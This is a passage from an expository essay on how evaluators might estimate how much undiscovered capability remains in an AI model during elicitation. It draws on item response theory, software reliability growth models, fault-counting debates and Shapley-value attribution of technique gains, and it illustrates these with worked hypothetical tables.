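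ln[p / (1 − p)]

In log-odds, the four scores are 2.20, 2.94, 3.66 and 4.37. The steps between them are 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71, which is almost a straight line with no ceiling. Both descriptions predict about 99.4% in the next round, but only the one with a ceiling implies that progress is running out.

The choice between raw scores and log-odds matters much less when the score levels off in the middle of the scale. With scores of 40, 50, 55 and 57.5%, the gap to 60% halves each time, and so do the log-odds steps of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.10, so both scales show a ceiling at 60%. The scales differ sharply near the ends. In log-odds, going from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%. The extra weight on small gains near zero may suit an evaluator looking for the first signs of a dangerous ability.

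Log-odds are also very sensitive to small flaws in a test. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, the best possible score is 99%. Measured against that maximum, the log-odds steps in the first example become 0.86, 1.01 and 1.80, so progress that looked steady now appears to accelerate. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts often cap extreme scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) limits scores to between 0.5% and 99.5%, so log-odds cannot exceed 5.29. The scores in the example would reach that limit two rounds later, and a curve fitted to them might then level off only because of the cutoff.

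One reason to treat percentage points as equal steps is that each extra point means the same number of additional tasks done, such as ten for a company with 1,000 tasks. The case for using log-odds instead comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so an extra unit of ability always adds one to the log-odds.

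*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) argues for the Rasch model from the fact that many benchmarks report only the total number of correct answers. Suppose that total contains everything the test can reveal about an AI model's ability. Then if the AI model gets exactly one of two questions right, which one it gets right can't depend on its ability. This is possible only if the log-odds of a correct answer on the two questions differ by the same amount at every level of ability, and the Rasch model follows.

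The assumption is strong, because it means that solving a hard problem and missing an easy one is no better evidence of ability than the reverse. Even where it holds, the equal steps apply to single questions, not to the overall score. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy (difficulty −3) and half are hard (difficulty +3). As ability rises from 0 to 4 in equal steps, the average score goes from 50% to 55, 63, 75 and 87%, and its log-odds rise by 0.20, 0.33, 0.56 and 0.77. An analyst who converted the percentages to log-odds would wrongly conclude that ability was accelerating.

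Real benchmark data don't settle which scale is right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their main model is an S-shaped curve much like the Rasch model's. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which treats each percentage point as an equal step in capability until the test becomes too easy or too hard. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line 86.8%. The zero point and unit of their capability scale are also arbitrary, so they set both using one benchmark.

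*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason to prefer an item response scale. Across 6,612 saved versions of language models, estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This simple relationship makes the scale appealing in practice, but it does not make the scale's steps equal in any deeper sense. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, stresses that ability in item response models is defined by the chosen formula and is not the observed accuracy. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) reviews the objection that any stretching of the ability scale that keeps the test-takers in the same order gives an equally valid model.

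Hernández-Orallo proposes a scale in bits, which has a true zero. In his test, a model must continue a sequence. A puzzle's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe its rule, given the visible terms and a language model's general knowledge, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens needed to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the search for the rule, so equal steps on the scale multiply the computing effort by the same factor. Across the 12 models he tested, performance fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79).

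This is probably the strongest claim to equal steps, but it holds only for puzzles of this kind, and the number of bits depends on the language model used to measure them. The description of one sequence was 272, 271 and 234 bits long when measured with three such models. For an ordinary benchmark, an analyst can at least fit the curve on both scales and check whether the ceiling appears on each. Forecasting whether the score will pass a stated level, such as 95%, also avoids part of the dispute, because the scores are in the same order on every scale.

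### What pass marks and categories throw away

Modelling scores also keeps information that sorting them into categories discards. *Knowing When to Stop* tests a method that ends an evaluation once its estimate of the score is precise enough. It compares pass-or-fail scores, whole-number grades from 0 to 10, and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high performance, with about 2,000 planned trials per case. The method saved an average of 73% of trials with pass-or-fail scores, 75% with grades and 95% with continuous scores, so continuous scoring needed about a fifth as many trials as either of the others.

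That ratio probably overstates how many extra trials an evaluator needs when scores are sorted into categories. The pass-or-fail results come from mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests, and the other results come from a writing test with a different AI model. Grades and continuous scores were both used on the writing test, but the method estimated the most common grade in one case and the average score in the other, with different rules for stopping. If scores follow a bell curve of known width, recording only whether each score is above or below the median discards about 36% of the information about their average, so the evaluator would need roughly 1.6 times as many trials rather than five times as many.

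The study also concerns a score that stays fixed while the evaluator measures it. It shows how soon the evaluator can stop repeating a test, but offers no evidence about whether a new prompt or tool would raise the score. It is indirectly relevant to elicitation because more precise scores produce a less noisy curve.

Truong and colleagues report an even larger advantage in simulations, where an item response model needed 30 to 60 times fewer test-takers when it used success probabilities instead of single pass-or-fail results. But they assumed that each probability was accurate to within about one percentage point. Measuring a success rate that precisely would take about 2,500 attempts on a task that a model solves half the time. The advantage is more realistic when the probabilities come directly from the model, as they can on multiple-choice questions.

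Even an exact score leaves out how the model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether that information could help once a benchmark had become too easy. AI judges compared pairs of correct solutions from different models, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict ability on harder questions. The prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that new models were as able as the average earlier one. The method was less dependable when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

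## One elicitation record counted in several ways

The rival event definitions are easiest to compare on a single set of results. In this hypothetical example, an evaluator spends five equal rounds of work trying to raise one AI model's score on a test of 100 tasks. In each round, the model attempts every task several times, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. The evaluator carries whatever helps into the next round. The scores contain no noise.

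| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 46 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 50 | 55 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| New technique family | – | command line | – | web search | – | folder of papers |

In rounds 2 and 4, the evaluator only refines earlier methods. At the start, the model succeeds on about 60% of its attempts at the 50 tasks it can solve. By the end, it succeeds on about 94% of its attempts at 65 tasks, so most of the 31-point gain comes from the model succeeding more consistently.

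### Fitting one curve by hand

The Goel–Okumoto model has two unknowns, the total *a* and the rate *b*. With equal rounds, the fraction of the remainder that survives each round is q = e^(−b). The expected number of events is a(1 − q) in the first round, and in each later round it is q times the number expected in the round before.

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a study of four software releases at Tandem Computers, gives the equations for fitting this model to weekly counts by maximum likelihood, the method that picks the values under which the observed counts are most probable. When the rounds are equal, the equations reduce to matching an average. Label each event with the number of rounds completed before its own, so that an event in round 1 gets 0 and an event in round 5 gets 4. Then choose q so that

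(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴) / (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴) = average label

and the total follows from

a = number of events / (1 − q⁵)

The five rounds added 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 newly solved tasks, 15 in all. Their average label is (5×0 + 4×1 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 1×4)/15, or 1.333. The left side is 1.323 when q is 0.70 and 1.348 when q is 0.71, so q is about 0.704. The share of the total still to come is q⁵, or 0.173. The estimated total is therefore 15/0.827, or 18.1 tasks, of which 3.1 are left. The fitted curve gives 5.4, 3.8, 2.7, 1.9 and 1.3 new tasks for the five rounds, close to the actual counts, and 0.9 for a sixth.

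The same two formulas give every other row of this table.

| What counts as an event | Events in rounds 1–5 | q | Estimated total | Left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point of score | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.500 | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Each newly solved task | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.704 | 18.1 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Rise of at least 3 points over the best score so far | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.568 | 3.19 | 0.19 | 6% |
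| Rise of at least 3 points over the last counted score | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.882 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.773 | 5.53 | 1.53 | 28% |
| Every rise | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | none | no limit | – |
| Each technique family | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | none | no limit | – |
| Each family, with web search and the folder merged | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.568 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 6% |

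For the same five rounds of work, the estimate of how much is left to find ranges from almost nothing to no limit, depending on how a discovery is defined.

Counting score points leaves less to find than counting newly solved tasks, because the gains in points shrink faster. Each round adds half as many points as the last, so q is exactly 0.5 and the score levels off at 62. The number of newly solved tasks per round falls more slowly, from five to one over the same period, which implies that more are left to find. The two estimates are compatible because three more tasks would add one point to the score if the model solved each of them in a third of its attempts, and tasks that a model first solves late do tend to be ones it solves rarely.

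The rows for rises depend almost entirely on where the minimum falls. Counting rises discards their sizes, so the first three rounds look identical, and the only sign of slowing is that events stop. A three-point minimum makes them stop after round 3. Lowering it to 1.5 points lets in the two-point rise of round 4, and the estimated remainder becomes eight times as large. With no minimum, the events don't stop at all and the fitted curve is a straight line of one rise per round. (A straight line still makes a forecast for round 6, and whether endless rises could add up to a limited gain is a matter for the decision to stop.)

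Which earlier score the evaluator measures the three-point gain from matters even more than the choice between three points and 1.5. The round 5 score of 61 is only one point above the best score so far, but it is three points above 58, the last score that counted. The Ladder, a competition rule, measures from the last counted score, so it would record a discovery in round 5, and the remainder would go from 0.19 to 4.6 rises.

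New technique families appear at an even pace, in rounds 1, 3 and 5, so the fitted curve again shows no slowing. If the evaluator treats web search and the folder of papers as one family, the round 5 event disappears and the fit predicts almost no families left to find. If the evaluator instead merges the command line with web search, because both are live tools, the events fall in rounds 1 and 5 and the fit still gives no finite total. This estimate changes when a merger removes a late family, whereas the Chao1 estimate changed when rare families were merged.

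### When a total is finite

The matching formula explains why two rows have no total. Its left side rises from 0 when q is 0 to 2 when q is 1, and a steady stream of events would average 2, the middle of the range from 0 to 4. A finite total therefore requires an average below 2, so the events must fall, on average, in the first half of the effort. When the average is 2, the best fit has no slowing, and above 2 the events are speeding up, which the Goel–Okumoto curve cannot represent.

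Statisticians first worked out conditions of this kind for the older Jelinski–Moranda model. *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (Littlewood and Verrall, 1981) gives a necessary and sufficient one. *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* (Littlewood and Sofer) restates it as a requirement that, when the waits between failures are plotted in order, the least-squares line slopes upwards. Littlewood and Sofer find this intuitively appealing, since a model of growing reliability can hardly be expected to fit data that show no growth. *Solving maximum likelihood equations for two-parameter software reliability models using grouped data* (Knafl, 1992) gives existence conditions for several models when the data are counts per interval, as they are here.

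The estimate can be infinite even when the true total is finite. Littlewood and Sofer point out that data simulated from the Jelinski–Moranda model, with a finite number of faults, will sometimes fail the condition by chance. The problem mostly affects small samples, but for one real system in Musa's failure data it lasted for the first 150 failures.

The exact threshold differs a little between the two models, with consequences for anyone counting rare events. Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, prove a theorem about a more general model, in which some faults are easier to find than others. When all faults are equally easy to find, it reduces to the Jelinski–Moranda case. For n events recorded at exact times, the estimated remainder is infinite if the average event comes at or after a fraction

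(n + 1) / 2n

of the test. That is 50.5% for 100 events, which is practically the halfway rule, but 60% for five events and 67% for three.

Their theorem also has a lower threshold. If the average event time is at or before a fraction 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) of the test, the estimated remainder is exactly zero. This cutoff is about 19% of the way through the test for 100 events and 55% for three. With three events, the estimate is therefore neither zero nor infinite only when the average falls between 55% and 67%.

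If each of the three technique families in the constructed record arrived in the middle of its round, their average position is exactly halfway through the effort. The Goel–Okumoto model then gives no finite total, while the Jelinski–Moranda model estimates that no families are left to find. For the five score rises, which also average halfway, the Jelinski–Moranda model estimates that about one is left. The models differ because Jelinski–Moranda assumes a fixed number of faults, while Goel–Okumoto lets the number vary around an average. Pai calls the two models mathematically equivalent, and their average curves are the same, but with only three events this difference is enough to change the estimate of remaining families from no finite number to zero.

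An estimate that nothing remains to be found is no more trustworthy than an estimate that the remainder is infinite. In another of Musa's systems, Littlewood and Sofer found that the Jelinski–Moranda estimates from the 25th failure onwards implied that the program had no faults left, yet it failed again each time.

### The same gain in smaller units

The 31 score points in the table overstate the number of separate events, so the large count and exact fit are less of an advantage than they seem. The Goel–Okumoto model is meant for Poisson counts and, as Karanta notes, assumes that counts in different intervals are independent. A score gain is a measurement on a scale, and 16 points gained from one new tool are hardly 16 separate events.

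The Poisson assumption also fixes how uncertain the data are. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so an expected gain of 16 points would have a standard deviation of four points. If the evaluator records the same gain in tenths of a point, the expected count is 160 and its standard deviation is 12.6 tenths, or 1.3 points. The actual variation between runs depends on the number of tasks and attempts, not on the unit used to record the gain.

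Counting in tenths multiplies every count by ten but leaves the average label unchanged and q at 0.5. The estimated total becomes 320 tenths, with 10 tenths left, which is the same 3%. But the stated relative error of the total gain falls by a factor of √10, from 1/√31 (18%) to 1/√310 (5.7%), without any new information.

Wood's method for calculating confidence limits turns this into a practical difference. It finds limits for b and converts them into limits for the total. For the constructed record, the 95% limits are:

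| Unit | Number of "events" | Points left, lower limit | Points left, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths of a point | 310 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Points | 31 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Steps of five points | 6.2 | almost 0 | no limit |

An evaluator who wanted to show that elicitation was nearly finished could get a reassuring interval by adding a decimal place.

Wood noticed the underlying fault because Tandem had multiplied its defect counts by a constant to keep the real figures confidential, and he needed to know which results would still hold. He shows that the estimated total scales with the data, as it should, but that the maximum-likelihood confidence limits do not.

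Least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the data, avoids this fault. Its usual confidence limits depend on how far the points lie from the curve, so they scale with the unit. Wood preferred least squares for estimating the total but found those limits too narrow to be credible. On the constructed scores, the limits would have zero width because the curve passes through every point.

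Newly solved tasks are real counts, so they leave less room for this trick. A test with 1,000 similar tasks instead of 100 would produce about ten times as many events, and the narrower limits would be justified to the extent that the extra tasks were independent evidence. Splitting each original task into ten parts that the model tends to pass or fail together would mostly repeat the decimal-place trick.

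### How little a handful of events can settle

Even the 15 new tasks are a small sample, so an estimate of 3.1 tasks left is much less informative than it looks. By Wood's method, the 95% interval for the number left starts at 0.4 and has no upper limit. The useful upper limit is 35, the number of unsolved tasks in the test, which does not depend on the curve.

The Laplace trend test checks whether new tasks are appearing less often over time by comparing the average time of the events with the midpoint of the testing period. Gaudoin (1992), in *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, studied the test for five models, including Goel–Okumoto, and found that it has excellent properties for several of them. In the version for five equal rounds, the average label is 1.33, about 1.8 standard errors below the 2 expected if new tasks appeared at a steady rate.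 This is some evidence of slowing, but many statisticians would want more.

The rows with two to five events are worse. If four rises fell at random in five rounds, with no more than one per round, they would all fall in the first four rounds one time in five. The estimate of 5.53 rises rests on that pattern alone. Miller, in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, warns that models of this kind cannot be used to distinguish a program with no bugs left from a program with one bug left, so the table's remainders of 0.13 and 0.19 are not good evidence that no further technique or record exists. Those rows show how a definition changes an estimate, but fits to so few events should not be used as forecasts.

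Small samples also make the calculation unreliable. A week before the estimates for Tandem's third release began to settle, Wood fitted the curve to the 48 defects then known. The fit gave a total of 5,000 defects with effort measured in hours of testing, and 400 with effort measured as a percentage of planned hours. The right answer was about 100. In theory, the unit of effort should not affect the total, but when many totals fit almost equally well, the software that searches for the best one can stop at almost any of them. Wood's estimates generally became stable only about 60% of the way through a test.

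More effort doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates don't converge on the true values even if testing goes on forever, because each program has only a finite number of faults to find. If the true average is five faults per program, a particular program may contain three or eight. Endless testing would reveal that program's exact count, but the tester would still know the average only to within about two.

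Each total in the table follows correctly from its counts, but this establishes less than it may seem to. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, separates three questions: whether a model is mathematically valid, what shape the fitted curve has, and what can be inferred from the data about the process that produced them. In one example, a curve fitted to 14 days of failures only bends upwards. Extending it to 21 days, with no new data, adds a turning point halfway through day 15. Both descriptions of the curve are correct, but the observations contain no evidence of the turn. Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring the number of such turns in the underlying process. On 200 simulated histories designed to be difficult, it gave a single definite answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

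### A real test counted in two ways

Definitions don't always matter this much. Tandem's testers filed a problem report whenever something seemed to go wrong, and developers later decided which reports described new defects. Around 40% of the reports didn't, mostly because someone had already reported the same defect. For two releases, Wood fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to both the count of all reports and the count of new defects.

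| Release | What counts as an event | Found | Estimated total | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Problem reports | 195 | 278 | 30% |
| 2 | Defects | 120 | 184 | 35% |
| 3 | Problem reports | 101 | 147 | 31% |
| 3 | Defects | 61 | 84 | 27% |

If Wood multiplied the estimated total of reports by the fraction that had turned out to be defects, he got 171 defects for release 2 and 88 for release 3, close to the direct estimates of 184 and 84. The reports even had an advantage. They were more numerous, so the estimates settled earlier, and nobody had to wait two weeks for developers to classify them. (Agreement between the counts is no guarantee of accuracy. Wood's count of further defects in the first year, which includes those found in Tandem's own use and reports still awaiting analysis, was 20 for release 3, near the 23 predicted, but only eight for release 2, where the prediction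 was 64. Very few customers used release 2.)

The two counts agree because reports remained a fairly steady multiple of defects throughout each test. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the total but not its timing, and the share left depends only on timing. In the constructed elicitation record, the multiple falls from 3.2 points of score per newly solved task in the first round to one point per task in the last two.

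A minimum size can be harmless for a similar reason. Wood counted only the two most severe of four classes of defect because testers seldom reported the milder ones. If severe and mild defects turn up at the same pace, leaving out the mild ones lowers the total without changing the share still to be found. But score rises usually get smaller as elicitation goes on, so a minimum removes mainly the late ones, which lowers the estimate of how much remains to be found.

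Before fitting anything, an evaluator can check whether the choice between two definitions of a discovery matters by dividing one count by the other in each round. If the ratio holds steady, both definitions will give nearly the same estimate of the share of discoveries left to find. If it drifts, the definition whose count slows down sooner will give the smaller estimate.

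## Whether one discovery can be separated from another

In the constructed record, the score rose by four points in the round that added web search. Nobody knows how much web search would have added if the evaluator had tried it before the command line. If it would have added ten points, then the sizes of the discoveries, and perhaps their number, depend partly on the order in which the evaluator tried the tools. Software faults have the same problem, and software engineers have argued about it for decades.

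### Two people, one set of failure reports

Munson and Nikora (2002), in *Toward A Quantifiable Definition of Software Faults*, complain that the most widely used definitions of a fault aren't measurable. Two people who apply the same definitions to the same failure reports may count different numbers of underlying faults, and their disagreement adds noise to any model that uses the counts.

To remedy this, they defined the number of faults in a 2006 version of the work as the number of source tokens (small units of code such as names, numbers or operators) that change each time a programmer submits new code. Two people with the same files will always get the same count. *Paper* (2009), a blog post about that version, calls the solution "bold, simple, and ludicrous".

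*On Faults and Faulty Programs* (Jaoua, Frias and Mili, 2014) gives the example of a programmer who has left out a path that takes 20 lines to add. If each token added or changed counts as a fault, this one oversight might count as a hundred. The paper also describes a program that should square a number and find the remainder after dividing by 5, but doubles the number instead. The obvious repair changes one token. A programmer could also leave the doubling alone and correct for it afterwards, and the same failure would then count as several faults.

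Even an arbitrary rule can be useful if everyone applies it in the same way. Nikora and Munson (2004), in *The effects of fault counting methods on fault model quality*, developed a counting standard for a space mission at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and compared it with two existing methods. The new counts gave better models for predicting faults from how much the code had changed. (If the standard itself counts changed code, part of the improvement may come from measuring much the same thing twice.)

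### When a repair defines the fault

In *What is a fault? and why does it matter?* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2017), the computer scientist Ali Mili and his co-authors define a fault by its repair. They object that the standard definition, something incorrect in a program, leaves "incorrect" unexplained. Under their definition, part of a program is a fault if replacing it could make the program strictly more correct. The new version must correctly handle every input that the old one did, and at least one more. This requires knowing what the whole program should do, but not what the programmer intended for a particular line.

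Faults in this sense can still be hard to count. One of Diallo and colleagues' programs counts the letters in a text and contains two mistakes: it adds two for each capital letter instead of one, and it doesn't recognise Z as a capital. Correcting the first mistake fixes the count for texts whose capitals are all from A to Y. Correcting only the second fixes nothing, because each Z would then count as two. As far as they can tell, the Z mistake isn't a fault until the other is corrected. Similarly, in elicitation, debugging advice that needs a command line can't help a model until it has one.

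Another program should add up items 1 to N of a list but adds items 0 to N − 1. Changing only the start or only the end of the range makes the program fail on some inputs it previously got right by luck, so the two changes together repair one fault. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, call this a unitary fault with a multiplicity of two. A programmer could instead keep the range and have the program read item i + 1 wherever it now reads item i. Either repair makes the program correct, but doing both breaks it again. Diallo and colleagues therefore distinguish a program's fault density, the number of faults (here two), from its fault depth, the smallest number of repairs that would make it correct (here one).

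The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program with ten faults has nine after one repair. Diallo and colleagues compare this to removing black balls from a bucket of white ones, and argue that the number of faults left actually depends on which fault is repaired and how. In *Quantifying Faultiness*, Khaireddine and Mili (2021) criticise testing researchers' related habit of making N deliberate changes to a program and then saying it has N faults. They made eight changes to tcas, a small aircraft collision-avoidance program often used as a benchmark, and concluded that it would be wrong to say it had eight faults. In their view, such a claim has no clear meaning until someone states five parameters, and the number of faults is a poor measure of how faulty a program is.

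A program can have more or fewer faults than the number of changes made to it. Some changes cancel out or have no effect, while others leave a problem that a programmer could repair in more than one place. Diallo and colleagues made three changes to a program that factorises numbers, then had software try 48 small edits at each step. Two of the first 48 edits improved the program. One did not lead to a full repair, and the other led back to the original program after two more repairs. The experiment showed that the altered program had at least two faults and needed at most three repairs, but did not establish the exact number of faults.

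Faults can also hide one another. Al-Bataineh (2025), in *Foundations and Challenges of Multi-Fault Program Repair*, gives the example of a payment function in which a faulty check stops the program before it reaches a mistake in the arithmetic. Repairing the check exposes the arithmetic mistake, so the repair seems to have caused a new failure. Al-Bataineh regards independent faults as the exception, but argues from definitions and small examples, not new measurements. Other evidence, including Musa's 15-project study of failure data, suggests that interactions matter less in practice. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, explain that testers rely on the "coupling effect" to keep such masking rare, since tests that detect all the simple faults usually detect most of the complex ones too.

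### The size of a fault and the size of a gain

*A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) defines a fault's semantic size as the share of inputs for which it makes the program's output wrong. That share can be very different from the amount of code involved. Typing a minus sign instead of a plus may make every output wrong. Calculating a mean instead of a median takes different code but gives the same answer for many lists.

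Offutt and Hayes report on 55 faults that researchers had inserted into C++ programs. Between 80% and 100% of the test cases detected 15 of the faults, 20% to 52% detected another 14, and 0.9% to 10% detected the other 26. Measured by the share of test cases that detected them, the largest faults were about a hundred times the size of the smallest, yet each adds one to a fault count. Differences in size are therefore not enough to rule out counting score gains.

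A technique's score gain measures something similar. If a technique raises the score on a 100-task test from 40 to 55, and the model still solves every task it solved before, the technique has corrected the output for 15% of the inputs. Both measures also depend on the mix of inputs, which for a score gain is the mix of tasks in the test. Offutt and Hayes would ideally weight inputs by how often users supply them.

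The two measures differ when two techniques solve some of the same tasks. Suppose technique A lets a model solve 15 new tasks and technique B lets it solve 12, with nine tasks in common. Together they add 18, and whichever technique comes first gets credit for the shared nine.

Suppose a program has one fault that makes 15 inputs fail and another that makes 12 fail, again with nine in common. Repairing the larger fault first fixes only six inputs, because the shared nine keep failing until the second repair, which fixes 12. The last repair gets the credit for the shared inputs because they need both repairs, whereas either technique alone is enough to solve a shared task.

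Testers can usually ignore this because they count each repair as one, whatever its size. An evaluator could also count every technique that helps at all, but the second of two techniques may add nothing or do harm, like the second repair in the list-adding program.

### Gains that depend on order

The overlapping techniques show how the order in which they are found changes a count. The base score is 40, technique A alone raises it to 55, B alone raises it to 52, and both together raise it to 58. The table shows what two evaluators would record if they found the techniques in opposite orders.

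| Order | Gains in points | Discoveries of at least 5 points | Points left on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 15, then 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B, then A | 12, then 6 | 2 | 6 |

Both evaluators end with the same setup and the same score, but the minimum-size rule gives one of them twice as many discoveries. A curve fitted to the score also depends on the order in which techniques are added. In the first order, the second gain is a fifth of the first, so the Goel–Okumoto curve levels off at 58.75. In the second order, it is half of the first, and the curve levels off at 64. Two rounds are far too few for a real forecast, but order can affect longer records in the same way. An evaluator who starts with the most powerful techniques will see the curve flatten sooner.

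A standard way to remove the effect of order is to average over every possible order:

credit for a technique = average of (score just after adding it − score just before)

Technique A adds 15 points when applied first and 6 when applied second, so its average credit is 10.5 points. Technique B adds 12 points when applied first and 3 when applied second, so its average credit is 7.5. The two credits add up to the full 18-point gain, and both techniques now count as discoveries if the minimum is five points.

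Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Applied to elicitation techniques, it credits each one with the average gain from adding it, taken over every possible order. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to the modules of an AI agent and finds that each module's contribution varies with the task. The calculation needs a score for every combination of techniques but not for every order, so five techniques require 32 setups, even though they can be added in 120 orders.

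A discovery curve also requires a date for each discovery, and an averaged credit has none. The analyst could instead average the gains by the order in which techniques arrive. The first technique adds 13.5 points on average and the second adds 4.5, which gives a curve with 2.25 points left to discover. But that curve assumes the evaluator picks techniques in random order, which few evaluators do.

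Averaging also doesn't settle what counts as one technique. Suppose A is web search, and the evaluator lists a second search engine that does exactly the same job as a separate technique. Each engine and B then get six points, so all three count as discoveries. With a third identical engine, each engine gets 4.25 points and B gets 5.25. B is now the only discovery, although web search alone still adds 15 points. An evaluator therefore has to decide which techniques belong to the same family before averaging.

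### What experiments on combined techniques have found

Several experiments from 2026 measure how techniques for improving AI agents combine. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They tested every combination of three tools: error messages from Lean's compiler, a search for definitions, and drafts from a smaller specialist model. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two AI judges agreed that it matched the original.

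*ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to office-work agents, "skills" and "meta", separately and together. The table shows the gains in percentage points, and its last column applies a five-point minimum.

| Techniques | First alone | Second alone | Both | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and compiler messages (Zhang and colleagues) | +13.25 | +41.5 | +42.25 | 2 if search comes first, 1 if compiler messages do |
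| Skills and meta, Gemini 3.1 Pro (*ClawsBench*) | +47 | +54 | +50 | 1 in either order |
| Skills and meta, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (*ClawsBench*) | +22 | +26 | +39 | 2 in either order |

The Lean results closely resemble the constructed example. Search raises the success rate from 19.75% to 33%, and compiler messages then raise it to 62%. In the opposite order, compiler messages raise it to 61.25%, and search adds only 0.75 points, or three theorems, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the compiler messages supply most of what the agent would have learned by searching. In either order, some of the first tool's gain may come from letting the model work in several steps, because the baseline is a single answer with no tools.

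In the *ClawsBench* rows, the order in which the two techniques are added doesn't change the number of discoveries, though with Gemini 3.1 Pro it does change which technique gets the credit. Their effects overlap almost completely for that model but are roughly additive for Flash-Lite, a smaller model. Whether they count as one discovery or two therefore depends on the model as well as on the techniques.

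Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model evaluates its own work. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on questions that require combining several facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, tools had an average credit of 0.177 and planning had −0.029. Adding reflection to tools lowered this model's score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version from 0.369 to 0.441. (Ten repeated runs confirmed the loss, but the gain comes from a single run.)

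Liu also has the best evidence that order may not matter much. A formula that gives each addition a fixed effect, regardless of the rest of the setup, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Allowing for interactions between pairs worsened predictions for left-out setups. If effects were purely additive, each addition would give the same gain in any order. But this result depends heavily on tools, because every setup with them scored higher than every setup without them. A formula can fit such data well and still miss how the other four additions affect one another. Liu reports, for example, that some additions do harm in one setup and help in another.

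### Whether a fixed convention is enough

Software engineers have always relied on conventions to count faults, which is a good argument for using fault models in elicitation too. At Tandem, counting problem reports and counting defects gave similar estimates of the share of faults left. On this view, an evaluator only needs to set the counting rule in advance. The rule would specify the starting setup, what counts as one technique, the minimum gain, and whether to use the gains as they arrived or average them over orders. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) similarly says that researchers who credit part of an agent with an improvement should state what changed, which outcome it affected and what resources it used, because extra guidance, more computing or more chances to fix mistakes can all raise success.

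The opposing view is that software bugs can be counted by their repairs, so the count doesn't depend entirely on the convention. Klees and colleagues, for example, could group crashes into bugs by checking which repair stopped each one. Mili and his co-authors weaken this argument by showing that the same program can have several sets of repairs. In *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili describe a failure as something people can observe and a fault as a hypothesis about its cause. Similarly, in elicitation, people can observe that a task was solved, but crediting web search for it is a hypothesis.

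A tester can check each repair to a program against a fixed specification, and the repairs end when the program is correct. Fault depth is the program's distance from that end point. Elicitation has no equivalent, because there is no specification for how well a model should score and nobody knows the best possible setup.

The closest thing to a fix is probably to remove one technique from the final setup and measure how far the score falls. In the constructed example, removing A lowers the score by six points and removing B lowers it by three, regardless of which was added first. But these losses account for only nine of the 18 points gained, because neither technique gets credit for the shared tasks. If the setup contains two identical search engines, removing either one doesn't change the score, and the evaluator would conclude that search had contributed nothing.

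A convention for separating discoveries therefore seems enough for comparing periods of work on the same model, provided the evaluator doesn't change it partway through. It gives weaker support for treating a fitted total as the number of discoveries remaining in the model, because the same techniques applied in another order could have produced a different total. Testers have less of this problem as long as most repairs help whatever order they are made in.

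An evaluator with a few techniques can measure how much the order of adding them matters by testing every combination and counting the discoveries in each order. For the three tools in the Lean experiment, if a discovery requires a gain of at least five points, three of the six orders give one discovery and the other three give two. Ten techniques would require testing 1,024 combinations, so the evaluator would have to test a random sample of orders instead.

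## What remaining capability must mean for a decision to stop

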